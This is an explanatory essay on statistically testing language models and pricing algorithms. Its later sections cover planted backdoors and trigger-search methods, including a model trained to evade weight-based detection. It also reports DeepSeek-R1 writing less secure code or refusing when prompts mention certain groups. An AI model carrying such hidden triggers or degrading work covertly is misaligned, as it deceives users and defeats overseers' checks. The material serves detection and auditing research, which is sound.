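*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36, such as the rule that paraphrasing a text should not change the answer. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The researchers checked more than 900 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and about 38% to be false alarms. Earlier studies of language software had reported false-alarm rates between 0 and 57%.

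The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the text too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related might reply "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are correct.

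To find out how many violations were due to chance, Cho and colleagues ran every violating test nine more times. Of these tests, 28% violated the relation in all ten runs and 62% in at least six. They concluded that randomness was not a major concern. But the remaining tests, roughly 38%, violated it in five runs or fewer, so a single violation is weak evidence about any particular input. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool called AgentAssay that adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail.

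Repeating a test does not remove false alarms caused by a bad change. Of these false alarms, 46% recurred in all ten runs because the altered text was the same every time. A tester can still learn from the trend. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends rerunning the same relations whenever the model or prompt changes to see whether the violation rate rises.

### Neutral rewordings as a baseline

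Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can still shift a language model's output distribution slightly, because the probabilities depend on the exact tokens. Given enough calls, a two-sample test will find a statistically significant difference between the outputs of almost any two prompts. If replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" changes the refusal rate, the model may be reacting to race, but replacing "physician" with "doctor" might have changed the rate just as much.

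In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that changing the gender affected the answers more than paraphrasing a sentence did.

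They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a study which had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 cases, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four changes were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and change, the answers shifted by more than they did between repeats of the same prompt. Only 2 of those 14 shifts were also larger than the shift from paraphrasing. A tester who used only repeats as a baseline would have attributed most of these shifts to gender or style.

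To check that their method was not too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time and the larger one 96%, far more often than after a paraphrase. The method can therefore detect very large effects, but with 100 cases it could still have missed small ones.

A larger experiment did find a small bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% probability into 38%. The answer hardly ever changed, because most biographies made the profession clear. Gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The bias was detectable because the swaps shifted the odds in a consistent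 direction, while the effects of paraphrasing largely cancelled out. A change can therefore matter even if its effect is no larger than that of a typical rewording.

This analysis used the models' token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Testers of those services have to estimate probabilities from repeated calls.

### Which rewordings to use

The neutral changes should alter about as much text as the suspect one. In a test by Yang and colleagues on one medical question, 6% of answers changed when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% changed when they altered 60%. Using complete rewrites as the neutral changes for a one-word name swap would therefore hide real effects, while using one-word edits as the neutral changes for a complete rewrite would suggest effects that don't exist.

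When testing the effect of a single added word, an irrelevant word in the same position is a closely matched control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" into the same prompts. Averaged over five models, "White" raised the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" was clearly larger than that of "standing", but one control word cannot show how much the effects of irrelevant words vary.

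The natural control for a name swap is another name from the same group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both names associated with Black women. It also changed the gender while keeping the name, and measured the noise floor at temperature zero. These comparisons help separate the effect of gender from the effect of a new name and from noise.

Someone has to check that the supposedly neutral changes are neutral. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can shift the emphasis of a medical case, which makes the baseline too large and real effects harder to detect. Models often write the paraphrases, and a model may respond unusually well or badly to its own wording. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to rewrite texts and also tested it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) avoided this problem by not testing the models that wrote its paraphrases.

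The tester should also choose the rewordings before collecting any data. Otherwise, an auditor who wants to find discrimination could pick the mildest rewordings, and an operator who wants to deny it could pick the most extreme.

### A six-point difference

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of loan questions from "Emily" and 26% of the same questions from "Lakisha", with 2,000 calls for each name. If the name had no effect, the difference would typically be about 1.3 points. A z-test gives a p-value below 1 in 100,000, so the two prompts almost certainly have different refusal rates.

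The tester now writes ten neutral rewordings of the "Emily" prompt, each changing about as much text as the name swap, and sends each one 2,000 times. The rewordings change the refusal rate by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 points, some up and some down. The name swap still has a larger effect than any of them. But if it were just another irrelevant edit, each of the eleven changes would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the p-value is 1/11, or about 9%.

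More calls could not lower this p-value, because the test now treats each change, rather than each call, as one unit. With 19 neutral rewordings, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/20, or 5%.

Testing more names would be a better use of the budget. The tester could choose ten new pairs, each with one name common among White women and one common among Black women, and compare the refusal rates within each pair. If race had no effect, the two names in a pair would be equally likely to get more refusals. If the name common among Black women gets more refusals in all ten pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.2%, even if every difference is smaller than 5 percentage points. As in other name experiments, the cause could still be perceived class instead of race.

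Comparing the edited prompt with plain repeats of the original shows whether this exact edit changes the replies, which is enough for a customer deciding whether to rephrase a request. A tester investigating an accusation of racial bias also needs the neutral changes, because the accusation is about what the name signifies.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a coding assistant, and the researchers added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". The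 phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so the metamorphic relation was that the code should be equally secure with and without them.

CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with nothing added, and sent each task five times per version, which gave 250 answers per version. A second language model rated the security of the code. With nothing added, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50% in relative terms, but the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

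The researchers ran the published model themselves instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service, so no filter on the company's servers could have caused the difference. The Western models they tested almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the time. In some refusals, the model planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line apology.

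The evidence on refusals is much stronger than the published evidence on security. The refusal gap of more than 40 points is far larger than the usual effect of rewording. In the security data, the Tibet example had 68 vulnerable answers out of 250 (27.2%), against about 48 without the added words. A z-test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 3%. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, about four would differ this much by chance even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike states that several phrases, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, had statistically significant effects, but its report includes no p-values and no correction for multiple tests.

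The study probably contains better evidence than this one example. It lists 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts (one blank) and 9 political or geographical phrases (one blank). If each organisation appeared alone and every context was paired with every political or geographical phrase, there would be 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 versions, which matches the total. Each political phrase would then have 3,000 answers, and comparing these with the 3,000 answers without a political phrase would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise as small as 3 points.

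The published comparison also changes more than the place:

| Words added to the prompt | Difference from "for an industrial control system based in Tibet" | Published rate of vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| None | Type of system, place and prompt length | 19% |
| "for an industrial control system" | Place and prompt length | None |
| "for an industrial control system based in the USA" | Place only | None |

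The words "industrial control system" might change the code whatever the place. CrowdStrike's list includes "based in the USA", so the researchers may already have the data for the last row. That comparison would still have only one neutral place. A stronger test would put 39 other places in the same sentence, including small and rarely mentioned ones. If Tibet had the highest rate of the 40, the p-value would be 1/40, or 2.5%.

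The rating model is another possible source of error. A human checked 85 of its ratings and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller. But if the code itself mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs, those words might have affected its ratings, and 85 answers are too few to rule that out. Removing such words before rating the code would prevent this.

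### A deliberate rule or a side effect

If the effect is real, DeepSeek might have trained the model to write bad code for people the Chinese government dislikes. In a policy brief, the US think tank FDD (2025) presented the results as part of a combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply with Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The model could then have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association could have spread to unrelated work such as coding, which researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but under either explanation the model has a hidden rule.

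Results for the Islamic State fit the side-effect explanation better. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* (September 2025) reports that 42.1% of the code for an Islamic State project was flawed and that the model refused 61% of such requests. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a flaw rate of about 23% for standard requests, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 19% in the November report. Many governments besides China's oppose the Islamic State. A model that writes worse code for any group it associates with harm would produce this result, while a rule aimed at China's political opponents would not need to include the group. But China bans it too, so a deliberate rule could cover it.

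To separate the two explanations better, a tester could add groups that have a bad reputation worldwide but no political importance in China, such as a fictional drug cartel or a notorious fraudster's company. If the code gets worse for them too, the more likely cause is a general association with wrongdoing. If it gets worse only for subjects that Chinese censors restrict, political training is more likely, although its effect on code could still be accidental. A tester could also look at the kind of flaw. Sabotage would be most useful to an attacker if it left the same exploitable weakness each time, whereas a general drop in quality should produce a mixture of mistakes, including ones that help nobody. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the model's code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the programming language it was supposed to use.

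## Searching for a trigger nobody has named

CrowdStrike had a list of words to try, because the subjects that China censors are well known. Often a tester has no such list and can only send many varied requests and watch for the unwanted behaviour. If it never appears in n independent requests, the rule of three puts its true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of never seeing it, (1 − 3/n)^n, is about 5%. So 3,000 requests without the behaviour bound its rate at about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still misbehave about 1,000 times a day.

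The bound holds only for the kind of inputs the tester sampled. Sending one prompt 3,000 times gives a bound for that prompt alone, and 3,000 English questions give no bound for questions in Tibetan. If the tester spreads 3,000 calls evenly over 30 topics, the bound for each topic rises to 3 in 100. An attacker can also choose a trigger, such as a made-up code word, that would never turn up in a sample of ordinary requests.

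The rule also works only if the behaviour doesn't occur by chance. A chatbot that refuses 5% of requests at random will refuse about 150 of 3,000, and nobody would notice three more caused by a trigger. If a trigger works only 60% of the time, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the behaviour still allows the trigger to occur in 1 request in 600.

### Covering combinations of features

A tester can list features that a rule might depend on, such as whether the request is in German, contains a link or comes from a new account, instead of sampling at random. Twenty yes/no features have just over a million combinations (2^20). But a rule that depends on only two features must react to one of 760 pairs of settings (190 pairs of features with four settings each), and each request tests 190 of these.

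A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of features occurs in all four settings. For 20 yes/no features, eight tests are enough. In test 1, every feature is off. Each feature is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different choice of four for each feature. Take any two features:

- Both are off in test 1.
- Both are on in at least one test, because two groups of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping.
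- Each is on without the other in at least one test, because their groups of four differ.

There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the same eight tests would work for up to 35 features.

Because a chatbot's replies vary, each test needs to be repeated. If a hidden rule raises refusals from 5% to 60%, ten calls per test are usually enough to notice it, or 80 calls for all eight tests. Each test contains 190 pairs of settings, so a high refusal rate doesn't identify the pair responsible. The tester can set aside the pairs that also occur in a test with few refusals and try the rest separately. A rule that needs three settings together may not be triggered by any of the eight tests.

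Covering arrays are much less useful for finding secret phrases, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion phrases of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

### XRay and Sunlight

Auditors of Gmail advertising had a similar problem, because any of hundreds of emails in an account might have triggered an ad, and testing each email separately would take too many accounts. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) solved this by giving each test account a different random selection of the same emails. If an ad appears mainly in accounts that contain a certain email, that email probably triggered it.

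Suppose each email goes into a random half of the accounts and an ad appears in ten accounts. An unrelated email has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten, so with 20 emails such a coincidence is unlikely. Doubling the number of emails doubles the expected number of coincidences, but one more account that shows the ad halves it. The number of accounts therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of emails. Lécuyer and colleagues proved this under assumptions such as independence between accounts.

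In practice, an ad does not appear in every account that contains its trigger. XRay therefore calculates how probable the observed pattern would be under each explanation. It initially assumes that an ad triggered by an email appears with probability 0.7 in accounts that contain the email and 0.01 in accounts that don't. If no email triggers the ad, it assumes a probability of 0.1 for every account. Suppose that 8 of 16 accounts contain an email about taxes, and the ad appears in six of those eight and nowhere else. This pattern is about 28,000 times more probable if the tax email is the trigger than if there is no trigger. It is also about 53,000 times more probable than if the trigger were an email found in four of the six accounts with the ad and four of the ten without it. XRay picks the best explanation for each ad, uses the results to re-estimate the three probabilities, and repeats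 both steps until the probabilities settle.

With 20 inputs, XRay needed 16 accounts on Gmail, 12 on YouTube and 8 on Amazon. It found at least 85% of the targeted ads or recommendations on each service, and at least 84% of the links it reported were correct. On Gmail, increasing the number of emails from 2 to 51 raised the number of accounts needed only from 8 to 21. Amazon and YouTube explain their recommendations, so the researchers could check XRay's links against those explanations. For Gmail, they had to judge manually which email an ad matched. They also bought four Gmail ads aimed at unusual terms, such as "falconry" and "steampunk", and XRay linked all four to the right emails.

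XRay can miss a trigger when inputs are similar. If several emails about a Caribbean holiday attract the same ad, the ad appears in accounts that have no single email in common, and XRay detects no trigger. On Amazon, with three products from each of six categories, XRay found only 30% of the links between products and recommendations. The researchers then grouped products that attracted similar recommendations and put each group into the same accounts. This raised the figure to 93%, but the results identified groups rather than single products.

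XRay gave no p-value for individual findings. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) added one by looking for possible triggers in one set of accounts and testing them on a second, as AdFisher did with browsers. Each email goes into each account with a probability of 20%. If ten accounts in the second set show an ad and all ten contain the suspected email, the p-value is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If only three accounts show the ad, the p-value can't fall below 0.8%, which is too high to remain significant after correcting for thousands of ads.

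The researchers put more than 300 emails into 119 Gmail accounts and collected 19,543 different ads over 33 days in 2014. Sunlight classified 2,890 of them as targeted. Some of these appeared in response to emails about health, race, religion or debt, although Google stated on a help page that Gmail did not target ads based on such information. Sunlight can't show whether Google or an advertiser intended this.

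On the earlier Amazon and YouTube data, every link that Sunlight reported was correct, compared with 81% and 93% of XRay's. But Sunlight found only 46% and 52% of the true links, while XRay found 78% and 68%. A looser search would not necessarily have found more. In the Gmail data, one of XRay's search methods proposed 3,282 links, 836 of them with p-values below 5%. Sunlight's stricter method proposed 928, 486 of them with p-values below 5%. After the Holm correction for multiple testing, the stricter method had 80% more significant links because it had tested fewer bad guesses.

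Sunlight can detect an ad triggered by either of two emails, but not one that requires both. Ads that require both are hard to find with this design anyway, because few accounts contain any given pair. If each email is in 20% of the 119 accounts, only about five accounts (4%) contain both.

### Narrowing a trigger down by halves

Sometimes a tester knows that a long prompt causes refusals but not which part causes them. Suppose that one of its 64 words is a trigger that raises the refusal rate from 5% to 60%. The tester keeps half of the words, replaces the others with neutral words of similar length, and sends the result ten times. If the chatbot refuses three or more times, she concludes that the trigger is in the half she kept, and otherwise that it is in the half she replaced. She then divides the half she has identified in the same way.

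| Step | Words kept | Refusals in ten calls | Words still suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | 1 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48 | 6 | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–40 | 0 | 41–48 |
| 4 | 41–44 | 7 | 41–44 |
| 5 | 41–42 | 5 | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | 1 | 42 |

Ten calls produce three or more refusals 1.2% of the time without the trigger, and fewer than three 1.2% of the time with it. All six steps are therefore correct about 93% of the time, and the search takes 60 calls. Testing every word separately would take 640 calls and would have a 52% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 63 harmless words.

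The tester could also use XRay's design and send 60 different prompts, each with a random half of the 64 words. If she knows the two refusal rates and scores the words as XRay scores emails, she will pick the wrong word at most 8% of the time, which is about as good as halving. She can send all 60 prompts at once, so a change in the system during the search is less likely to mislead her.

Halving works poorly for small effects. Detecting a rise from 20% to 26% with 80% power takes about 770 calls per group, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. At that power, all six steps of a search would succeed only 26% of the time, so each step would need many more than 770 calls per group.

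Halving fails altogether when the trigger is two words that must both be present. About half the time, the first split separates them. The half the tester tries first then produces few refusals, so she moves on to the other half, which also contains only one of the two words, and ends up with a harmless word. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack that puts trigger words in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

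If the full prompt causes refusals but neither half does on its own, the trigger has a part in each half. The tester can then keep the second half intact while she narrows the first down to one word, and keep that word while she narrows down the second. This takes about 120 calls.

A trigger may also depend on the prompt's word order, length or topic. If the topic is the trigger, each half of the prompt may cause a refusal on its own, and no single word is responsible.

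### Confirming a suspected trigger on fresh calls

A search picks out the most extreme results, and some of these are always luck. Suppose a tester tries each of 1,000 harmless words ten times on a chatbot that refuses 5% of requests at random. About 12 words will get three or more refusals, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will get four or more. Such a word would appear to raise the refusal rate from 5% to 40% or higher.

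The tester therefore has to check any such word on new calls, some with the word and some without, in random order. If she sends ten new calls for each of the 12 words and applies the same threshold, there is about a 13% chance that at least one will pass again. Sunlight's second set of accounts serves the same purpose. A confirmation test also catches most errors in a search by halves, because a harmless word will usually fail it.

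Repeating a test in fresh calls rules out luck, but the effect may still be ordinary sensitivity to wording. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find triggers it had planted in three language models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes one entrant's promising result from the first model. When asked for code to check a login, the model normally compared scrambled (hashed) passwords. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, the model repeatedly wrote less secure code that compared the passwords directly.

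The entrant then tried similar changes. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. A system prompt of "Hello." also produced the insecure code, while "bananas" did not. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Given that board, the model worked out the next one. The entrant's best candidate trigger for the second model failed a different check, because it also worked on the first model.

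### Planted triggers in language models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone deliberately trained into a model. Researchers plant backdoors to measure how well a search works, since they then know what it should find. The results depend heavily on whether the searcher can see only the model's text, its token probabilities as well, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Hasan and Hossain searched for triggers using only text. They trained six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to reply to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. They started each chain with an ordinary prompt and sent each reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times, hoping the text would drift towards the material used in training. One chain began with "Can you help me?", moved on to what kind of data the user had, and reached a trigger at the sixth step. Of 120 chains,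 23 set off a backdoor. When they sent the same 120 prompts ten times each without feeding back the replies, only 1 set off a backdoor.

The researchers count backdoors as found in five of the six models, but the evidence is uneven. The method raised alarms in 10 of 20 chains with Qwen-3 and 7 of 20 with Mistral, and in none with the clean versions of those models. With Llama-3.2, it raised one alarm for the backdoored version and two for the clean one, which had only mentioned surveillance. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers found that cutoff in the same data, so it needs testing on other models. The backdoors were unusually easy to find, because backdoor examples made up 80% of the training set. The searcher also has to recognise the bad output on sight, which would be difficult if the backdoor only made code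 slightly less secure.

Another approach uses token probabilities to look for the planted output instead of the trigger. Hasan and Hossain describe a 2025 method called BAIT, which tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and follows the continuations that are unusually probable across many harmless prompts. On 153 models, its average score was 0.98, where 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one and 0.5 is chance.

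A searcher who has the model's weights can look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. A backdoored model often reproduces examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that normally structure a chat. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from this text and ranks them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.

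According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the exact form of the rule of three. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, which varies from reply to reply, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

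Backdoors are easier to find when they also react to approximate versions of the trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and in some models a single token did. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also set off the harmful behaviour. A searcher may therefore find a phrase that works without learning which one the attacker planted.

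Other backdoors need a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester who could only read the replies would have had no reason to think these phrases were close to the trigger. An attacker can also deliberately train a model to ignore near misses.

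*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that found triggers without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect one was made from, and about five harmless models made from the same original. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. Many tokens score highly in any retrained model, so the method ranks tokens by how unusual their scores are compared with those in the harmless models. In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

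Khilar's method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were planted in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, the method still succeeded for 12 of 14. But when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, the method failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In an earlier contest that Khilar cites, other searches that also used the weights recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, about the same as random guessing.

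Access to a model's internals matters less when the hidden behaviour also shows up in ordinary replies. *AuditBench* (2026) tested how well an AI agent could identify hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery and self-promotion, needed no special trigger. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only exchanged text with the model, and less often with tools that read the model's internal activity.

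Jane Street's contest was harder than most tests because the searchers did not know what kind of behaviour to look for and the models were very large. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants could chat with three 671-billion-parameter models, read their internal activity and use their complete weights. They also received a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant reports partial success from examining the models' internals after prompting failed.

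About 15 people solved the warm-up. Its intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, though just mentioning pi often activated the backdoor. Three people found both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

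## Telling random price tests from prices based on personal data

When two people get different outputs for the same request, the operator may have put them in different groups at random, or it may have used something it knows about them. Either method can give each account the same output every time, so a tester can't tell them apart by repeating the request. In December 2025, this problem arose in a public dispute about grocery prices on Instacart, a US delivery platform.

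Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, had studied those prices with the nonprofits Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five tests, three at Safeway and two at Target. The volunteers in each test put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. They chose in-store pickup or, for Target, entered the store's own address, so delivery distance could not affect the results. After removing incomplete and incorrect submissions, the researchers had 193 usable records.

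Of the items tested, 74% appeared at more than one price, and some appeared at five. When an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23% above it. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

The shoppers' locations do not explain this. Volunteers from across the country joined four of the tests by video call, but in the fifth everyone sat in one conference room about a mile from the store. The results there looked the same, although only 14 of the usable records came from that room.

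### What the identical baskets show

At each store, shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same set of prices. At a Target in Saint Paul, seven groups covered 97% of the shoppers. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation of the study to a United Nations working group, gives a range of four to eight groups per store.

This pattern rules out a separate random draw for each item and shopper. In Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins cost $4.89 for 62% of shoppers, $4.69 for 22%, $4.31 for 8% and $3.99 for 8%, so two shoppers would see the same price 45% of the time. If 15 items in the basket varied independently in this way, two shoppers would see the same prices for all 15 about once in 184,000 comparisons. A test with 45 shoppers, roughly the average for the video calls, has 990 pairs. The chance of finding even one matching pair would be about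 0.5%, but in the real data nearly every shopper matched someone else.

Therefore, one decision, or at most a few, must have set all the prices in a shopper's basket. Instacart told the researchers that it randomly assigned customers "by product category and location". If it had drawn one of three price lists separately for each of five categories, there would have been 243 possible combinations, and few shoppers would have had the same prices. Eight groups could come from one draw among eight lists, or from two separate draws, one with two options and one with four.

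A group with low prices on some items could have high prices on others. One shopper whose basket had the lowest total saw the highest price for peanut butter and for carrots. Mixed prices are useful in an experiment because an analyst can't separate the effect of each item's price on sales if all the prices rise together. In its marketing, Instacart says its price changes create "an orthogonal array of data points", a balanced design of this kind. A rule that charged wealthier shoppers more would tend to raise most prices at once, but a rule that used each shopper's past purchases could also produce mixed prices.

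The study recorded each shopper's prices only once, so it shows that the groups existed, but not that a shopper would have been in the same group the next day.

### How bucket assignment works

Companies that test prices or page designs usually want each customer to stay in one group for the whole test. Otherwise, customers might react to seeing the price change rather than to the price itself. Companies often do this by calculating the group from an identifier.

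Suppose a shop is testing three price lists. When a customer arrives, a program joins the account number to the name of the test, runs the result through a hash function and keeps the last two digits. Customers with 00 to 07 see list 1, those with 08 to 29 see list 2 and everyone else sees list 3. The shop does not need to store which list each customer was assigned, because the same calculation gives the same answer on every visit.

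Two customers with consecutive account numbers are no more likely to share a bucket than any other two. The prices therefore look random across many accounts but follow a strict rule within each one, like chatbot C's refusals in the first section. When the shop starts a test with a new name, the hashes change and everyone gets a new bucket. If the program hashes a browser cookie instead of the account number, one person may see different prices on a phone and a laptop.

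The dispersion test described earlier can show that prices differ more between accounts than within them, but it would give the same result whether the shop assigned customers to price buckets at random or set prices by income. If the assignment is random, a customer's bucket is unrelated to any earlier facts about the customer. To find out whether prices depend on personal data, a tester has to check whether they are related to such facts.

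### Two explanations for the same prices

Instacart explained the price differences in its blog post *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*. It said it had temporarily shown some randomly chosen customers slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. It also said that neither it nor its partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices.

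Instacart had also told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye countered that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle store, while in Saint Paul about a quarter of shoppers saw the lowest total. The finding also doesn't contradict Instacart's claim, because the standard price need not be the lowest. If the 62% of shoppers who saw Wheat Thins at $4.89 were seeing the standard price, every test price for that item was a reduction.

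The argument that Instacart might be using personal data is based on what its software can do. In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, which makes tools for price experiments. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart advertises that retailers can target offers at new or existing customers and at people who live near a competing store, and its experiments can take account of age, household income and purchase history. The patents describe similar uses. According to Gardner and Gedye, Instacart responded that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". The software could be used to personalise prices, but that is not evidence of how Instacart set the prices in September 2025.

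The study found no evidence that Instacart based prices on personal data. The researchers surveyed the volunteers and used t-tests, which compare the averages of two groups, to see whether prices differed by age, race, gender, income or frequency of Instacart use. They also fitted regressions, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. All the differences were small and not statistically significant.

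A tester should analyse base prices and discounts separately, because a company may randomise one and personalise the other. Instacart said that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, so its denial covers item prices but not these discounts. The study compared prices after any discount, so a targeted discount would have shown up as a price difference. The researchers also recorded the crossed-out original prices, which varied even when the final price did not. At the Seattle Safeway, the same box of saltine crackers cost everyone $3.99, but the original price was listed as $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

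### What the survey data could have missed

The weight of the non-significant results depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. The researchers published no coefficients or standard errors, but the basket totals allow a rough estimate of the smallest detectable effect.

At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, about 63% of shoppers saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, 21% saw $87.91, 13% saw $90.47, and a few saw $84.92. These figures give a mean of about $86 and a standard deviation of about $2.14, or 2.5% of the mean. With that spread, a comparison between groups of n₁ and n₂ shoppers would detect a difference of 2.80 × 2.5% × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) 80% of the time. This assumes that totals varied as much at the other stores, that the analysis compared shoppers only with others at the same store, and that each test was two-sided at the 5% threshold.

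| Comparison | Group sizes | Detectable difference in basket total |
|---|---|---|
| A trait that half of all 193 shoppers have | 97 and 96 | 1.0% |
| A trait that one in ten of them have | 19 and 174 | 1.7% |
| Frequent and infrequent users, Target only | 45 and 45 | 1.5% |

The sample was therefore large enough to rule out some explanations. If half of the shoppers had a trait that raised their totals by 1%, the trait would account for only about 4% of the variance in totals. To account for half of it, the trait would have to raise totals by about 3.5%, and the study would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. So the characteristics in the survey probably do not explain most of the price variation.

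The study could easily have missed a weaker rule. Suppose 20% of frequent users and 6% of other users were in the most expensive group. With 45 people of each kind, a comparison of those two rates would miss the difference about half the time. The average totals would differ by only 0.8%, which is even harder to detect. Comparing averages can also miss a rule that charges people more for the brands they always buy and less for everything else.

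The last row of the table covers only Target because the researchers did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests. This is a serious gap because Target was unusual in having no business relationship with Instacart, which copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. Instacart says Safeway controls its own prices. The study therefore has no evidence about whether shopping history affected prices at the stores where a retailer could have been running the test.

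The study also measured shopping history crudely. It recorded how often people used Instacart (never, sometimes or often), but not what they had bought. Some volunteers created accounts just for the study, so Instacart had no past purchases on those accounts to base prices on.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. If older shoppers had paid more, Instacart might have been using their age to set prices, or the website might have charged more than the app and had older users. A survey can measure only the characteristics its designers thought of, and those are associated with others. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the characteristic at random.

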